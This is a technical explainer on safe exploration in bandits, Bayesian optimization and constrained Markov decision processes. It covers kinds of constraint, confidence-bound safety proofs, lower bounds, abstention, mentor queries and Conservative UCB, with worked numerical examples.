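# Safe exploration with provable constraint satisfaction during learning

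## What does it mean to satisfy a constraint while still learning?

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine that learns by trial and error can avoid harmful trials before it knows which ones are harmful. One branch of research develops algorithms with a mathematical proof that the learner will satisfy a safety constraint throughout learning, or violate it only to a bounded extent. The constraint is a limit on some quantity, such as a patient's pain or a company's loss of revenue. The main results concern three settings: repeated choice among a fixed set of options (bandits), the tuning of numerical settings (Bayesian optimization), and chains of decisions in which each action changes the situation (Markov decision processes). In all three, the proof relies on assumptions about a system the learner does not yet know, so the guarantee can fail if an assumption is false.

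### Safety during learning and safety afterwards

Deep brain stimulation treats tremor with electrical pulses from electrodes in the brain. For each patient, a clinician has to find pulse settings that suppress the tremor without side effects. *Automated deep brain stimulation programming with safety constraints for tremor suppression* describes a system that automates this search. A smartwatch measures the tremor, and an optimization algorithm picks the next setting to try. In a trial of 15 patients, nine with Parkinson's disease and six with essential tremor, the algorithm converged after about 15 settings when a clinician had fixed the maximum safe amplitude beforehand, and after about 18 when it had to find the tolerable range itself. Its final settings suppressed tremor about as well as those clinicians had already established.

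The patient also receives every setting tried before the final one. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge point out in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (2025) that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure or disturb movement and thinking, and sensitivity differs between patients. A search that causes a seizure on the ninth try has failed, even if it ends on a harmless setting. Longer searches expose the patient to more risk. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), which included spinal cord stimulation for tetraplegic patients, it took 300 to 400 iterations before physicians were confident that the algorithm had reached the whole safe region.

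In reinforcement learning, agents learn from rewards, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action (or the probability of each action) in every situation. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) distinguish safe exploration, which requires every intermediate policy to be safe, from general safe reinforcement learning, which requires only the final policy to be safe. Reinforcement learning research has often pursued the second, easier goal. Yang, Zheng and Li add that an agent with an accurate simulator can make its mistakes there. The problem arises when the agent must learn, or continue learning, in the real environment.

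*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts algorithms by when their safety guarantees apply. The most popular formulation limits expected total cost. Among the surveyed algorithms that learn online under that formulation, only DOPE has a safety guarantee during training. Several others have one after convergence, and many have none. According to *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026), most existing theory still guarantees safety only after convergence or only in expectation, and neither is enough where a single violation does damage.

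### Bandits, decision processes and confidence bounds

A bandit is the simplest model of learning by trial and error. In each round the learner picks one of several options, called arms, and sees a noisy reward for that arm alone. Regret is the total reward the learner loses compared with always picking the best arm. If the best arm earns 0.8 per round on average and the learner has collected 700 after 1,000 rounds, its regret is 100. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, count a learner as failing unless its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. A good learner's regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so a hundred times as many rounds bring only ten times the regret. Under a safety constraint, regret is usually measured against the best choice that satisfies the constraint.

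At each step of a Markov decision process, the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the action. In many versions the process restarts after a fixed number of steps, and each run is called an episode. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) also assigns a cost to each step and sets a limit on the expected cost. A bandit is the special case with one state and episodes of one step, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues note in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021).

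The rewards and costs are unknown, so the learner uses data to compute confidence bounds, which are upper and lower limits that contain the true value with high probability. Suppose an arm has costs between 0 and 1, and 200 pulls gave an average cost of 0.30. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent bounded observations, implies that the true mean is within 0.10 of that average with probability at least 95%. Four times as many pulls would halve the margin.

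That calculation holds for one arm at one time, but a learner uses its bounds repeatedly, so they need to be slightly wider. In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) choose the width so that the bounds computed at time t fail with probability at most 6δ/(π²t²), where δ is the failure probability chosen in advance. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... equals π²/6, these probabilities add up to at most δ, however long the run. The extra width is modest because it depends on t and δ only through a logarithm.

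An algorithm can use the same interval pessimistically, by assuming the worst value within the bounds, or optimistically, by assuming the best. An algorithm that is pessimistic about safety treats the arm above as having a cost of 0.40. Optimism about reward encourages exploration, because an option with few trials has wide bounds and therefore a high optimistic reward, which leads the learner to try it. The new data then either show that the option is good or lower its upper bound. Zheng and Ratliff's algorithm, like many others in the field, is optimistic about reward and pessimistic about cost.

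### Four kinds of constraint

"Safe during learning" can mean several things, and the algorithms differ in which of them they prove.

| Constraint | Condition | What it still permits | Defined this way by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action safe | The safety quantity is within its limit at every step | No unsafe step | Murali and colleagues |
| Every executed policy safe in expected cost | In every episode, the policy in use has an expected total cost no higher than the limit | Single episodes that cost far more than the limit | Liu and colleagues |
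| Cumulative reward never below a share of a baseline | At every round, the expected reward so far is at least a fixed share of what a default action would have earned | Bad rounds, once earlier rounds have built up a surplus | Wu and colleagues |
| Total violation bounded over the run | Expected cost minus the limit, summed over all episodes, stays below a constant however long the run | Some episodes under an unsafe policy | Liu and colleagues |

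Suppose an episode has two steps and a limit of 5 on its total cost. The first step costs 0 or 5 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent can take an action with no cost and no reward, or a rewarding action that costs 5. A policy that tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected cost of 2.5 + 2.5 = 5, exactly the limit. But in one episode out of four, it incurs both costs, for a total of 10. The policy still has zero constraint violation under the expected-cost standard, which defines violation as the amount by which the *expected* cost exceeds the limit.

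McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this construction and show that an episode can exceed the budget by any amount. If the first step costs 250 with probability 1 in 100 and is otherwise free, the coin-tossing policy again has an expected cost of 5, but one episode in 200 costs 255. They point out that a car cannot run on expected fuel, and propose a stricter rule, the anytime constraint, under which the running total must stay within the budget at every point in every episode.

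A stricter constraint can lower the achievable reward. Zheng and Ratliff simulate a bandit with two arms, in which the arm with the higher reward has a mean cost above the limit. The best policy under an expected-cost constraint pulls that arm 75% of the time and the lower-cost arm otherwise, which keeps the average cost within the limit. Requiring every arm pulled to have a mean cost within the limit would exclude the higher-reward arm. The mixture is acceptable if costs average out, as they do for a delivery firm's fuel bill but not for seizures.

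The baseline constraint also applies to a running total, this time of reward, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum reward at each step. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time while it tests new versions of its website. If the current version earns 100 a day, running it for nine days brings in 900, which is 90 more than the required minimum. The company can then earn nothing on the tenth day and still meet the constraint, because the minimum for ten days is 900.

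Liu and colleagues use an even weaker form of the bound on total violation. They subtract the limit from each episode's expected cost, add up the differences, and count the sum as a violation only if it is positive. An agent that alternates between policies with expected costs of 7 and 3 under a limit of 5 therefore has no violation by this measure, although half its policies are unsafe. A stricter measure would drop the negative differences before adding.

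Robotics often needs a constraint that is not in the table, a limit on the probability of a collision during an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost. The probability of entering a danger zone is never larger than the expected number of steps spent there, so capping the expected number at 0.05 also caps the probability at 5%, but the reverse is not true. A robot that enters the zone in one episode out of a hundred, and then stays for 50 steps, has only a 1% probability of entering, but its expected number of steps there is 0.5, ten times the cap.

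### How certain the guarantee is

The constraint and the certainty with which it must hold during learning are separate choices. Under the coin-tossing policy, chance already affects what happens in each episode. Learning adds a second source of chance, because noisy data may mislead the agent about which policies are safe.

Some guarantees hold with probability 1. McMahan and Zhu obtain this by letting the agent take an action only if the action's largest possible cost would keep the total within the budget. The agent must therefore know the largest possible cost of each action, which a learner that infers safety from noisy measurements does not know. In bandits, *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the baseline constraint to the rewards the learner actually receives (the sample path), whereas earlier work constrained expected reward with high probability.

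More often the guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ over the whole run. For Liu and colleagues, this means the policies of all K episodes are safe together with at least that probability. A guarantee for each step alone would be weaker, because an agent with an independent 1% chance of violation at each step has a 63% chance of at least one violation within 100 steps. In the guarantee of Mestres and colleagues, if each policy update has a failure probability of p, the bound for K updates holds with probability at least 1 − Kp. To keep the total at 5% over 1,000 updates, p must be 0.005%. This is practical because the number of trial episodes that their bound requires per update grows with the logarithm of 1/p and so rises less than threefold. They bound the size of the violation, which can be as large as the bias of the estimates plus a sampling error. An agent that needs no violation at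 all can aim for a limit that is tighter by that amount.

A guarantee that holds on average is weaker than one that holds with high probability. If a learner ends 20 above its required minimum in half of its runs and 10 below in the other half, it meets the requirement in expectation. That is little help to someone who will run it only once. Wu and colleagues prove versions of their result for both kinds of guarantee.

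A frequentist guarantee holds for each fixed environment that meets the assumptions, and its probability refers only to the process that generates the data, as Fiedler, Menn and colleagues explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). A Bayesian guarantee also averages over environments drawn from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs before any data are seen. It can therefore hold overall even if the learner often violates the constraint in environments that have low probability under the prior.

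### The proof that most of the algorithms share

Most of the safety proofs use the same short argument. Let c(x) be the true expected cost of option x, u(x) its current upper confidence bound, and d the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, c(x) ≤ u(x) for every option at every time. The learner takes only options with u(x) ≤ d, so when these bounds hold, every option it takes satisfies c(x) ≤ d. The probability of any violation during learning is therefore at most δ.

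Zheng and Ratliff apply the same argument to policies, whose average cost is a sum over states and actions. They assume that the agent knows how its actions change the state, so it can compute how often a policy will visit each state and take each action there. The agent multiplies these frequencies by the upper bounds on cost, adds the results, and accepts the policy only if the total is within the limit. The true costs are no higher than the bounds, so the policy's true average cost is within the limit too. Wu and colleagues check the surplus over the baseline. Before their algorithm tries a new arm, it computes a lower confidence bound on what the surplus would be afterwards, and it plays the default arm if that bound is negative.

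Murali and colleagues need a chain of such steps because their agent must judge ground it has never visited. Their motivating case is a Mars rover. They assume a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast safety can change with distance. Suppose safety must stay above 0, the lower confidence bound at a known spot is 2, and the constant is 0.5 per metre. Everything within 4 metres is then safe, and the rover may go there if it can also get back. New measurements certify more ground. The proof is by induction, showing that if all the ground certified so far is safe and the bounds are valid, the next piece is also safe.

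This argument doesn't involve reward, so a learner that repeats one safe action forever would satisfy the constraint. The better papers therefore also prove a bound on regret or convergence to a near-optimal policy. Not every algorithm follows this pattern. When no safe policy is known, Liu and colleagues estimate cost optimistically, add a safety margin that shrinks over time, and prove a bound on total violation.

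If the learner follows its rule, safety depends on whether the bounds are correct. As Fiedler and colleagues emphasize, they must hold for all inputs and all times at once, even though the learner selects its own data. They also require assumptions about the noise and about how untried options relate to tried ones. If safety on the rover's terrain can actually change by 1 per metre, faster than assumed, the spot 4 metres away may have a value of −2, but the rover will still certify it as safe and drive there. Before any data arrive, the bounds are too wide for any option to pass the check, so the algorithms usually start from a baseline policy or from an initial safe set of actions or settings already known to be safe.

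## Can a learner be safe with no prior knowledge of what is safe?

No algorithm can guarantee safety from the first step without some prior knowledge. Suppose a learner has ten actions, only one of them is safe, and nothing indicates which. The learner must give at least one action a probability of 10% or less on the first step. If that action is the safe one, the learner violates the constraint with a probability of at least 90%. For this reason, Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, assume that the learner is given an initial safe set. Even then, the learner may never improve if it has no safe way to learn about the other actions.

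### Two environments that look the same

Suppose a learner has one action that it knows to be safe, which earns 0.5 per round, and one untried action that would earn 0.8. The untried action is safe in environment A and unsafe in environment B, and the environments are otherwise identical. The learner's data look the same in both until it tries the new action, so the probability that it ever does is also the same in both. Trying the action in B is a violation, so a learner with a failure probability of 5% may try it in at most 5% of runs. In A, the same learner therefore misses the better action in at least 95% of runs. In each of those runs it earns 0.3 less per round than it could, or 300 less over 1,000 rounds, and the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run.

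*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls a starker version of this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One of two actions leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. The paper groups the ways around the problem by their assumptions. Most theory assumes that the agent can recover from any error, for example because the environment resets after each episode. A smaller body of work gives the agent prior knowledge, such as the constraint itself or a safe policy. The third group lets the agent ask for help.

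Prior knowledge can also be about how safety depends on the action. The argument above relies on two environments that differ only in the untried action. If safety changes smoothly across actions, or follows a formula with a few unknown numbers, the learner can get information about untried actions by measuring safe ones. Sridharan and Yoo determine when that information is enough.

### When the safe set cannot grow

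In Sridharan and Yoo's setting, the learner takes one action in each of T rounds. It then sees the loss (the opposite of reward) that every action would have had in that round, but only one noisy measurement of the constraint value of the action it took. An action is safe if its true constraint value is at most 0. The learner doesn't know the function that gives these values, but it knows a class of functions that contains it, such as all linear functions. Because the learner sees every action's loss, the difficulty comes from the constraint.

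After each round, the learner keeps only the functions in the class that fit the measurements so far. These functions form the version space, which defines two sets of actions. The optimistic set contains every action that is safe under at least one remaining function, and the pessimistic set contains those that are safe under all of them. If three functions remain and they give an action the values −0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, the action is in the optimistic set only. With high probability, the true function is never eliminated. If it remains, the pessimistic set contains only safe actions, and the optimistic set contains all the safe actions and perhaps some unsafe ones.

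The algorithm first uses an ordinary learning algorithm, which ignores safety, to propose an action from the optimistic set. It then replaces the proposal with an action from the pessimistic set and plays that action. The replacement may have a higher loss, but playing it yields a measurement, which is informative if the remaining functions assign different values to the action. Regret stays low if the learner gets enough information relative to the extra loss.

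The total disagreement a learner can encounter depends on the eluder dimension of the function class. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the function's values at earlier actions never determine its value at the next one to within a chosen accuracy. For linear functions of d variables, the eluder dimension is about d times a logarithmic factor.

Sridharan and Yoo's Proposition 4.6 describes the case in which the learner gets stuck. Suppose there is a set of actions with three properties:

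- Every action in the set is safe.
- Even if the learner knew the exact constraint value of every action in the set, each action outside it would still be unsafe under some function that matches those values.
- Every action in the set has a loss at least c* higher than the best safe action.

The proof gives the learner this whole set as its initial safe set, which can only help it. The learner can measure these actions as often as it likes, but because of the second property, no measurement will ever certify an action outside the set as safe. This extends the argument about environments A and B from one untried action to every action outside the set. Any algorithm that guarantees safety in every round therefore has a regret of at least T times c* over T rounds. If c* is 0.2, its regret is at least 200 over 1,000 rounds.

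They also prove a more general lower bound. If no replacement rule can keep the extra loss in balance with the information gained, and the average shortfall stays above zero as T goes to infinity, then such a set exists and regret grows linearly. This result is asymptotic. In the proof, the learner can measure its safe actions until the errors vanish, which takes unlimited time, so the theorem doesn't give a lower bound on regret for a run of a given length. The theorem also assumes that losses are the same in every round.

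### What a larger safe region is worth

Sridharan and Yoo illustrate the problem with a linear constraint on vector actions. The constraint value of action a is the inner product f·a, where f is an unknown vector of length at most 1. This value must not exceed 0, and the only action known to be safe is the zero vector. Since f·0 = 0 for every f, playing the zero vector yields only noise. The version space therefore never shrinks, and the pessimistic set still contains only the zero vector. In one dimension, f = 1 makes the negative actions safe and f = −1 makes the positive ones safe, but the learner never finds out which is true. Without the safety requirement the problem would be easy, since the eluder dimension is small and standard algorithms exist for both the losses and the constraint.

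Now let the limit be a positive number b instead of 0, and suppose the learner knows that every action of length up to b is safe. Then f has length at most 1, because if f were longer, the action of length b in the direction of f would exceed the limit. The learner can now take a small step in any direction and measure the result.

Its replacement rule is to shrink the proposed action towards zero until it falls in the pessimistic set. Δ is the largest difference between the values that the remaining functions give the proposed action. The action is in the optimistic set, so at least one function gives it a value of at most b, and none gives it more than b + Δ. Because the functions are linear, multiplying the action by b/(b + Δ) scales every value by the same factor, which leaves them all at b or less. With Δ = 0.5, the learner can safely play at least two thirds of the proposed action if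 b = 1, and at least half if b = 0.5. As measurements accumulate, Δ shrinks and the learner can play almost the full proposed action.

With linear losses, the resulting regret bound is of order (d/b)√T, up to a logarithm, so halving b doubles it. Leaving out constants and the logarithm, the bound for d = 5, b = 1 and 10,000 rounds is 500, or 0.05 per round. With b = 0.5 it is 1,000, or 0.1 per round, and the learner needs 40,000 rounds to bring the per-round bound back to 0.05. As b approaches zero, the bound grows without limit, which is consistent with the example of the zero vector. The best earlier bound for this setting grew as T to the power 2/3, because the algorithm explored first and then exploited.

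Here b is both the radius of the known safe region and the limit on the constraint value. The zero vector has a constraint value of 0, so b is also its slack, the distance between its value and the limit. In the first example the slack was zero. A learner can safely experiment in a region around a known safe action if that action has positive slack and the learner has a bound on how fast the constraint value can change. Slack has a similar role in constrained Markov decision processes.

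A model's other assumptions sometimes imply an initial safe set, so nobody has to supply one separately. *Safety by Design* (2026), which concerns choices from a continuous range of actions, presents its model as needing no prior knowledge of a safe action. But the zero action always satisfies the model's constraint, whose limit is above zero, and bounds on the unknown parameters and the inputs give the learner an interval of safe actions from the start.

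With a finite number of actions, the learner cannot take small steps, so Sridharan and Yoo instead require any two candidate functions to differ by at least a fixed amount on some action in the initial safe set. The learner plays the most informative safe action until one function remains, and its regret bound is inversely proportional to this minimum difference. For constraint classes beyond these examples, they prove that a suitable algorithm exists under their conditions but do not construct a practical one.

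### Constraints that hold only on average

The extra condition on the safe set is not needed if the constraint values only have to be small on average over the run. Sridharan and Yoo's algorithm for this case plays the proposal from the optimistic set without replacing it. In the example with the zero vector, it immediately tries other actions, some of which violate the constraint, and it learns f from the measurements.

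The proof uses the fact that each action the learner takes is safe under at least one remaining function, so its true value exceeds the limit by at most the disagreement between the functions. The eluder dimension limits the sum of these disagreements. For linear constraints the sum is of order d√T, up to logarithms, so the average violation per round tends to zero. Because disagreements are never negative, the bound holds even if safe rounds are not allowed to offset unsafe ones. Regret is no higher than that of the ordinary learning algorithm. The initial safe set is therefore so important because safety is required in every round.

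This result requires a fixed constraint function, although the function may depend on circumstances that the learner sees before it acts. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses another pair of environments to prove an impossibility result for constraints that change from round to round. The learner picks a number x between 0 and 1, and larger numbers earn more. In the first environment, the limit on x is always 0.5, but each measurement of the constraint value is off by 0.3 in a random direction. In the second, the measurements are exact, but the limit is randomly set 0.3 above or below 0.5 each round. The learner's observations have the same distribution in both environments.

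The learner loses reward in the first environment if it stays well below 0.5, but if it goes above 0.2, it violates the constraint in at least half the rounds of the second. Aggarwal proves that either its regret in the first or its total violation in the second must average at least 0.1 per round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds. The total violation counts every unsafe round in full.

When safe rounds may offset unsafe ones, Aggarwal's algorithm keeps regret to order √T even if no action is strictly safe. The largest net constraint violation over any stretch of consecutive rounds is of order √(T log T). No algorithm with regret of order √T can remove the logarithmic factor from this violation, even if the constraint is fixed and linear and the learner knows a safe action that lies exactly on the limit.

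### Abstaining

In many applications the agent can decline to act. Doing nothing is then a known safe action, but it is as uninformative as the zero vector, because the agent doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) ask what else such an agent needs.

Existing results with zero violation, such as those of Wu and colleagues for bandits and Liu and colleagues for CMDPs, generally assume that the harm from any single step has an upper bound and that the baseline satisfies the constraint with a known amount of slack. Together, these assumptions let an agent try unknown actions with a known probability. Suppose the baseline has an expected cost of 3, the limit is 5, and no action can cost more than 13. The agent may take an unknown action with probability 0.2, since 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 13 = 5. If the worst possible cost were 203,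 the permitted probability would be 0.01. If the cost had no upper bound, or if the baseline already cost 5, the permitted probability would be zero.

Liaw and Plaut drop the bound on harm. In each round, their agent sees an input described by n numbers and either abstains for a reward of 0 or commits to an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The origin represents the most familiar situation, and inputs farther from it are less familiar. They assume that committing has a positive reward at the origin, that this reward changes with the input at a rate of at most L, a known Lipschitz constant, and that inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

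Liaw and Plaut show the limits of caution with two reward functions that agree at the origin. Under the first, committing always earns 1, and under the second it earns 1 minus L times the distance from the origin. Suppose L = 1 and all 1,000 inputs of a run lie at distance 1,000. Committing even once loses 999 under the second function, while never committing misses a total reward of 1,000 under the first, so the agent cannot do well under both. In their analysis, the fixed input distribution therefore determines how often the agent meets such remote inputs.

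Their algorithm always abstains when the input lies outside a trusted region around the origin. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, T, or about 9.2 for 10,000 rounds. The algorithm divides the region into small cubes and commits in a cube until the data show that the reward there is negative. Regret has two parts. The first grows with T to the power (n + 1)/(n + 2), up to logarithms, where n is the number of input dimensions. The second is T times the probability that an input falls outside the region. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per round tends to zero. With one input dimension the exponent is 2/3, but with ten it is 11/12, which is close to linear growth.

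This guarantee is about regret, and it permits harmful actions inside the trusted region. With L = 1 and 10,000 rounds, a single harmful action can lose about 9. The radius also grows with the length of the run, so the algorithm accepts larger individual losses when it has more time to make up for them. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is fully irreparable, because a long enough run can absorb any fixed loss. The model therefore does not capture harms such as an injury to a patient, which later gains cannot offset.

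### Asking for help

An agent can learn about an action from a mentor without trying it. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models a catastrophe as an irreparable error. In each round the agent either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of all payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole run. Regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the agent's. The agent never observes payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

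The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from a similar input lowers the payoff by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. They call this local generalization.

These assumptions alone are not enough. If the agent asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret tends to 1, meaning the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The proof divides the range of inputs into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that an answer in one section gives no information about the others. Suppose L = 1 and there are 1,000 sections, 100,000 rounds and 100 questions. The agent gets no answer in at least 900 sections, where it can only guess. A wrong guess lowers the payoff by 1/4,000 on average, but the agent makes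 about 45,000 of them, so its chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe is about 0.001%.

A learner can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to be learned if mistakes were harmless. For this case, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for which both the total regret and the share of rounds spent asking the mentor tend to zero as the run gets longer. It keeps a weight on each candidate policy and usually follows one with a high weight. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action for a nearby input, and asks the mentor if not. The weights keep the number of mistakes low, and the check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

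The agent begins with no knowledge of which actions are safe, but the mentor supplies that knowledge, and the agent becomes only about as safe as the mentor. The agent may also need to ask many questions. The bound on their number grows with T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where n is the number of input dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million rounds is about 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten.

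Plaut and colleagues later extended the approach to decision processes with irreversible states, and proved that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the agent asks questions less and less often. That algorithm relies on exact distances between situations, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. Building such a detector remains a major open problem.

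## How does a bandit learner stay above a baseline at all times?

For many businesses, the known safe option is what they already do, such as running the current version of their website. Improving on this baseline without falling far behind it is what Wu and colleagues call the conservative bandit problem. Their main algorithm builds up a surplus by playing the baseline and uses that surplus to offset possible losses from experiments. They prove that with high probability the constraint holds in every round, and that the constraint adds only a limited amount to the regret.

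### The budget

The learner has K + 1 arms. Arm 0, the default, is the baseline, and the other K are alternatives. Arm i has a mean reward μi between 0 and 1, and each pull returns this mean plus random noise. The company chooses the fraction α of the baseline's reward that it is willing to lose. After every round t, the mean rewards of the arms pulled so far must add up to at least (1 − α)μ0t. The constraint applies to means, so low rewards caused by noise don't violate it.

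The budget is the margin by which the learner meets this requirement:

budget after t rounds = sum of the mean rewards of the arms pulled − (1 − α)μ0t

The constraint holds as long as the budget never falls below zero. Suppose the default arm has a mean of 0.5 and α is 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.45 per round. Each default play adds 0.05 to the budget. An arm with a mean of 0.6 adds 0.15, an arm with a mean of 0.4 subtracts 0.05, and an arm that earns nothing subtracts 0.45.

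A stricter rule would cap the learner's total shortfall at a fixed amount, however long the run. *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) shows that if a learner guarantees a regret of at most B relative to one arm, such as the baseline, its worst-case regret relative to some other arm is at least of order nK/B, where n is the number of rounds and K is the number of alternatives. Leaving out constants, this is 4,000 for four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and B = 10, and it grows in proportion to n. The learner finds out about an alternative only by pulling it, and a fixed cap allows too few pulls. If it could see every arm's reward in every round, it could meet the cap with almost no extra regret. Under Wu and colleagues' constraint, the permitted shortfall grows by αμ0 per round, so a longer run allows more exploration.

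### Saving first and exploring later

Wu and colleagues first consider a simple method called BudgetFirst. It uses UCB, a standard bandit algorithm that always pulls the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. BudgetFirst plays the default arm until the budget covers the worst regret UCB could incur over the whole run, then uses UCB to choose every arm after that.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCB's worst-case regret is √(Kn), or 200 for four alternatives and 10,000 rounds. Each play of the default arm lets the learner lose another 0.05 later, so it must play that arm 4,000 times before its first experiment to cover a loss of 200. If the default arm is much worse than the best arm, the learner loses most of the reward available in those rounds. The constraint therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by 1/(αμ0), which is 20 in this example.

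*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) showed that BudgetFirst saves far more than it needs. UCB's regret is measured against the best arm, but the constraint requires only 0.45 per round. If the best arm has a mean of 0.6, it earns 0.15 more per round than required. After x rounds of exploration, the learner's shortfall is therefore at most about 2√x − 0.15x, again without constants and logarithms. This peaks at 6.7 after 44 rounds and then declines, so 133 default plays are enough for a run of any length. Calculating this number requires knowing in advance how far the default arm is below the best arm, which BudgetFirst doesn't need to know.

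### Conservative UCB step by step

Wu and colleagues' main algorithm, Conservative UCB, saves only as much as the next experiment needs. In each round t it does the following:

1. It sets the upper and lower bounds of the default arm to μ0, which it knows.
2. For each alternative, it computes the average reward so far and a margin of √(ψ(s)/s), where s is the number of times it has pulled the arm and ψ(s) = 2 log(Ks³/δ). The upper bound is the average plus the margin. The lower bound is the average minus the margin, or 0 if that is negative. An untried arm has an infinite upper bound and a lower bound of 0.
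3. It selects the arm with the highest upper bound as the candidate, as UCB would.
4. It computes a lower bound on what the budget would be after pulling the candidate. To do so, it adds up the current lower bounds of the arms it pulled in earlier rounds, adds the candidate's lower bound, and subtracts (1 − α)μ0t.
5. If the result is at least zero, it pulls the candidate. Otherwise it plays the default arm.

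The learner chooses a candidate arm optimistically but checks the budget pessimistically. The check applies the newest bounds to past pulls too, so a pull that first counted as zero can gain value once more data raise the arm's lower bound.

In the example with μ0 = 0.5 and α = 0.1, the check in round 1 gives 0 − 0.45, which is negative, so the learner plays the default arm. After nine default plays, the check gives 9 × 0.5 + 0 − 10 × 0.45 = 0, so the learner makes its first exploratory pull in round 10. If the lower bounds of the alternatives are still 0, the next exploratory pull requires 18 default plays in total, since 18 × 0.5 − 20 × 0.45 = 0. The learner thus explores every tenth round while the lower bounds stay at 0. Each exploratory pull requires (1 − α)/α default plays, whatever the value of μ0, so with α = 0.01 it would require 99.

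This phase can last a long time. With four alternatives and a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, an arm that has averaged 0.6 keeps a lower bound of 0 for about its first 140 pulls. Wu and colleagues also give a more complicated formula for ψ that works better in practice and reduces this number to about 50.

### Why the constraint costs so little regret

According to Wu and colleagues' Theorem 2, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round with probability at least 1 − δ, and on the same event its regret is at most of order

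√(nKL) + KL/(αμ0)

where L = ψ(n) grows only logarithmically with n. The first term is the usual regret of UCB, and the second is the price of the constraint. Leaving out constants and L, the sum is 200 + 80 = 280 in the example, compared with 4,000 for BudgetFirst. For a million rounds, the figures are 2,080 and 40,000.

The safety part of the proof applies the usual confidence-bound argument to the budget. A pull that passes the check cannot make the budget negative if the bounds are valid, and playing the default always increases it.

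The regret part has to limit both the pulls of inferior alternatives and the plays of the default arm. UCB pulls an inferior arm only while its upper bound is above the best arm's mean. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best therefore gets at most 4L/Δ² + 1 pulls. With the tighter formula for ψ, L is about 18 in a run of 10,000 rounds, so an arm with a mean of 0.4 gets at most about 1,800 pulls when the best mean is 0.6.

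The bound on the number of default plays comes from the last round in which the learner played the default arm. The check failed in that round, so the credit from all the default plays was too small to cover the charges for the alternatives. A limit on those charges therefore also limits the number of default plays.

A good arm reduces the learner's credit only temporarily. After s pulls of the arm with a mean of 0.6, the learner has gained 0.15s relative to the requirement, but uncertainty about the mean can reduce its credit by up to √(18s). The net reduction is at most √(18s) − 0.15s, which peaks at 30 after 200 pulls and is zero after 800. The learner needs at most 600 default plays to cover it. For an arm with a mean of 0.4, the true loss over 1,800 pulls is 90, and uncertainty can add another 180, so the learner needs up to 5,400 default plays to cover the total of 270. Both limits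 on default plays depend on the length of the run only through L.

The constants in the detailed regret bound of Theorem 2 are large enough to matter. Suppose there are four alternatives to the default arm, one with a mean of 0.6 and three with a mean of 0.4. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 6,500, but always playing the default arm would give a regret of only 1,000. Over 100,000 rounds, the bound is about 7,500, compared with a regret of 10,000 for the default arm. The theorem therefore doesn't show that exploring is worthwhile over the shorter run, although the algorithm may do much better than its bound.

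### What no algorithm can avoid

Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound, Theorem 9. It applies to every algorithm whose expected total reward meets the constraint at the end of the run, provided μ0 is not too close to 0 or 1. For some values of the alternatives' means, such an algorithm has an expected regret of at least the larger of

K/((16e + 8)αμ0) and √(Kn)/√(16e + 8)

where e is about 2.718. For K = 4, n = 10,000 and αμ0 = 0.05, the two terms are about 1.6 and 28. The second reflects the ordinary difficulty of a bandit problem. Because it is the larger one here, the constraint doesn't raise the lower bound in this example. It would do so only if α were below about 0.6%.

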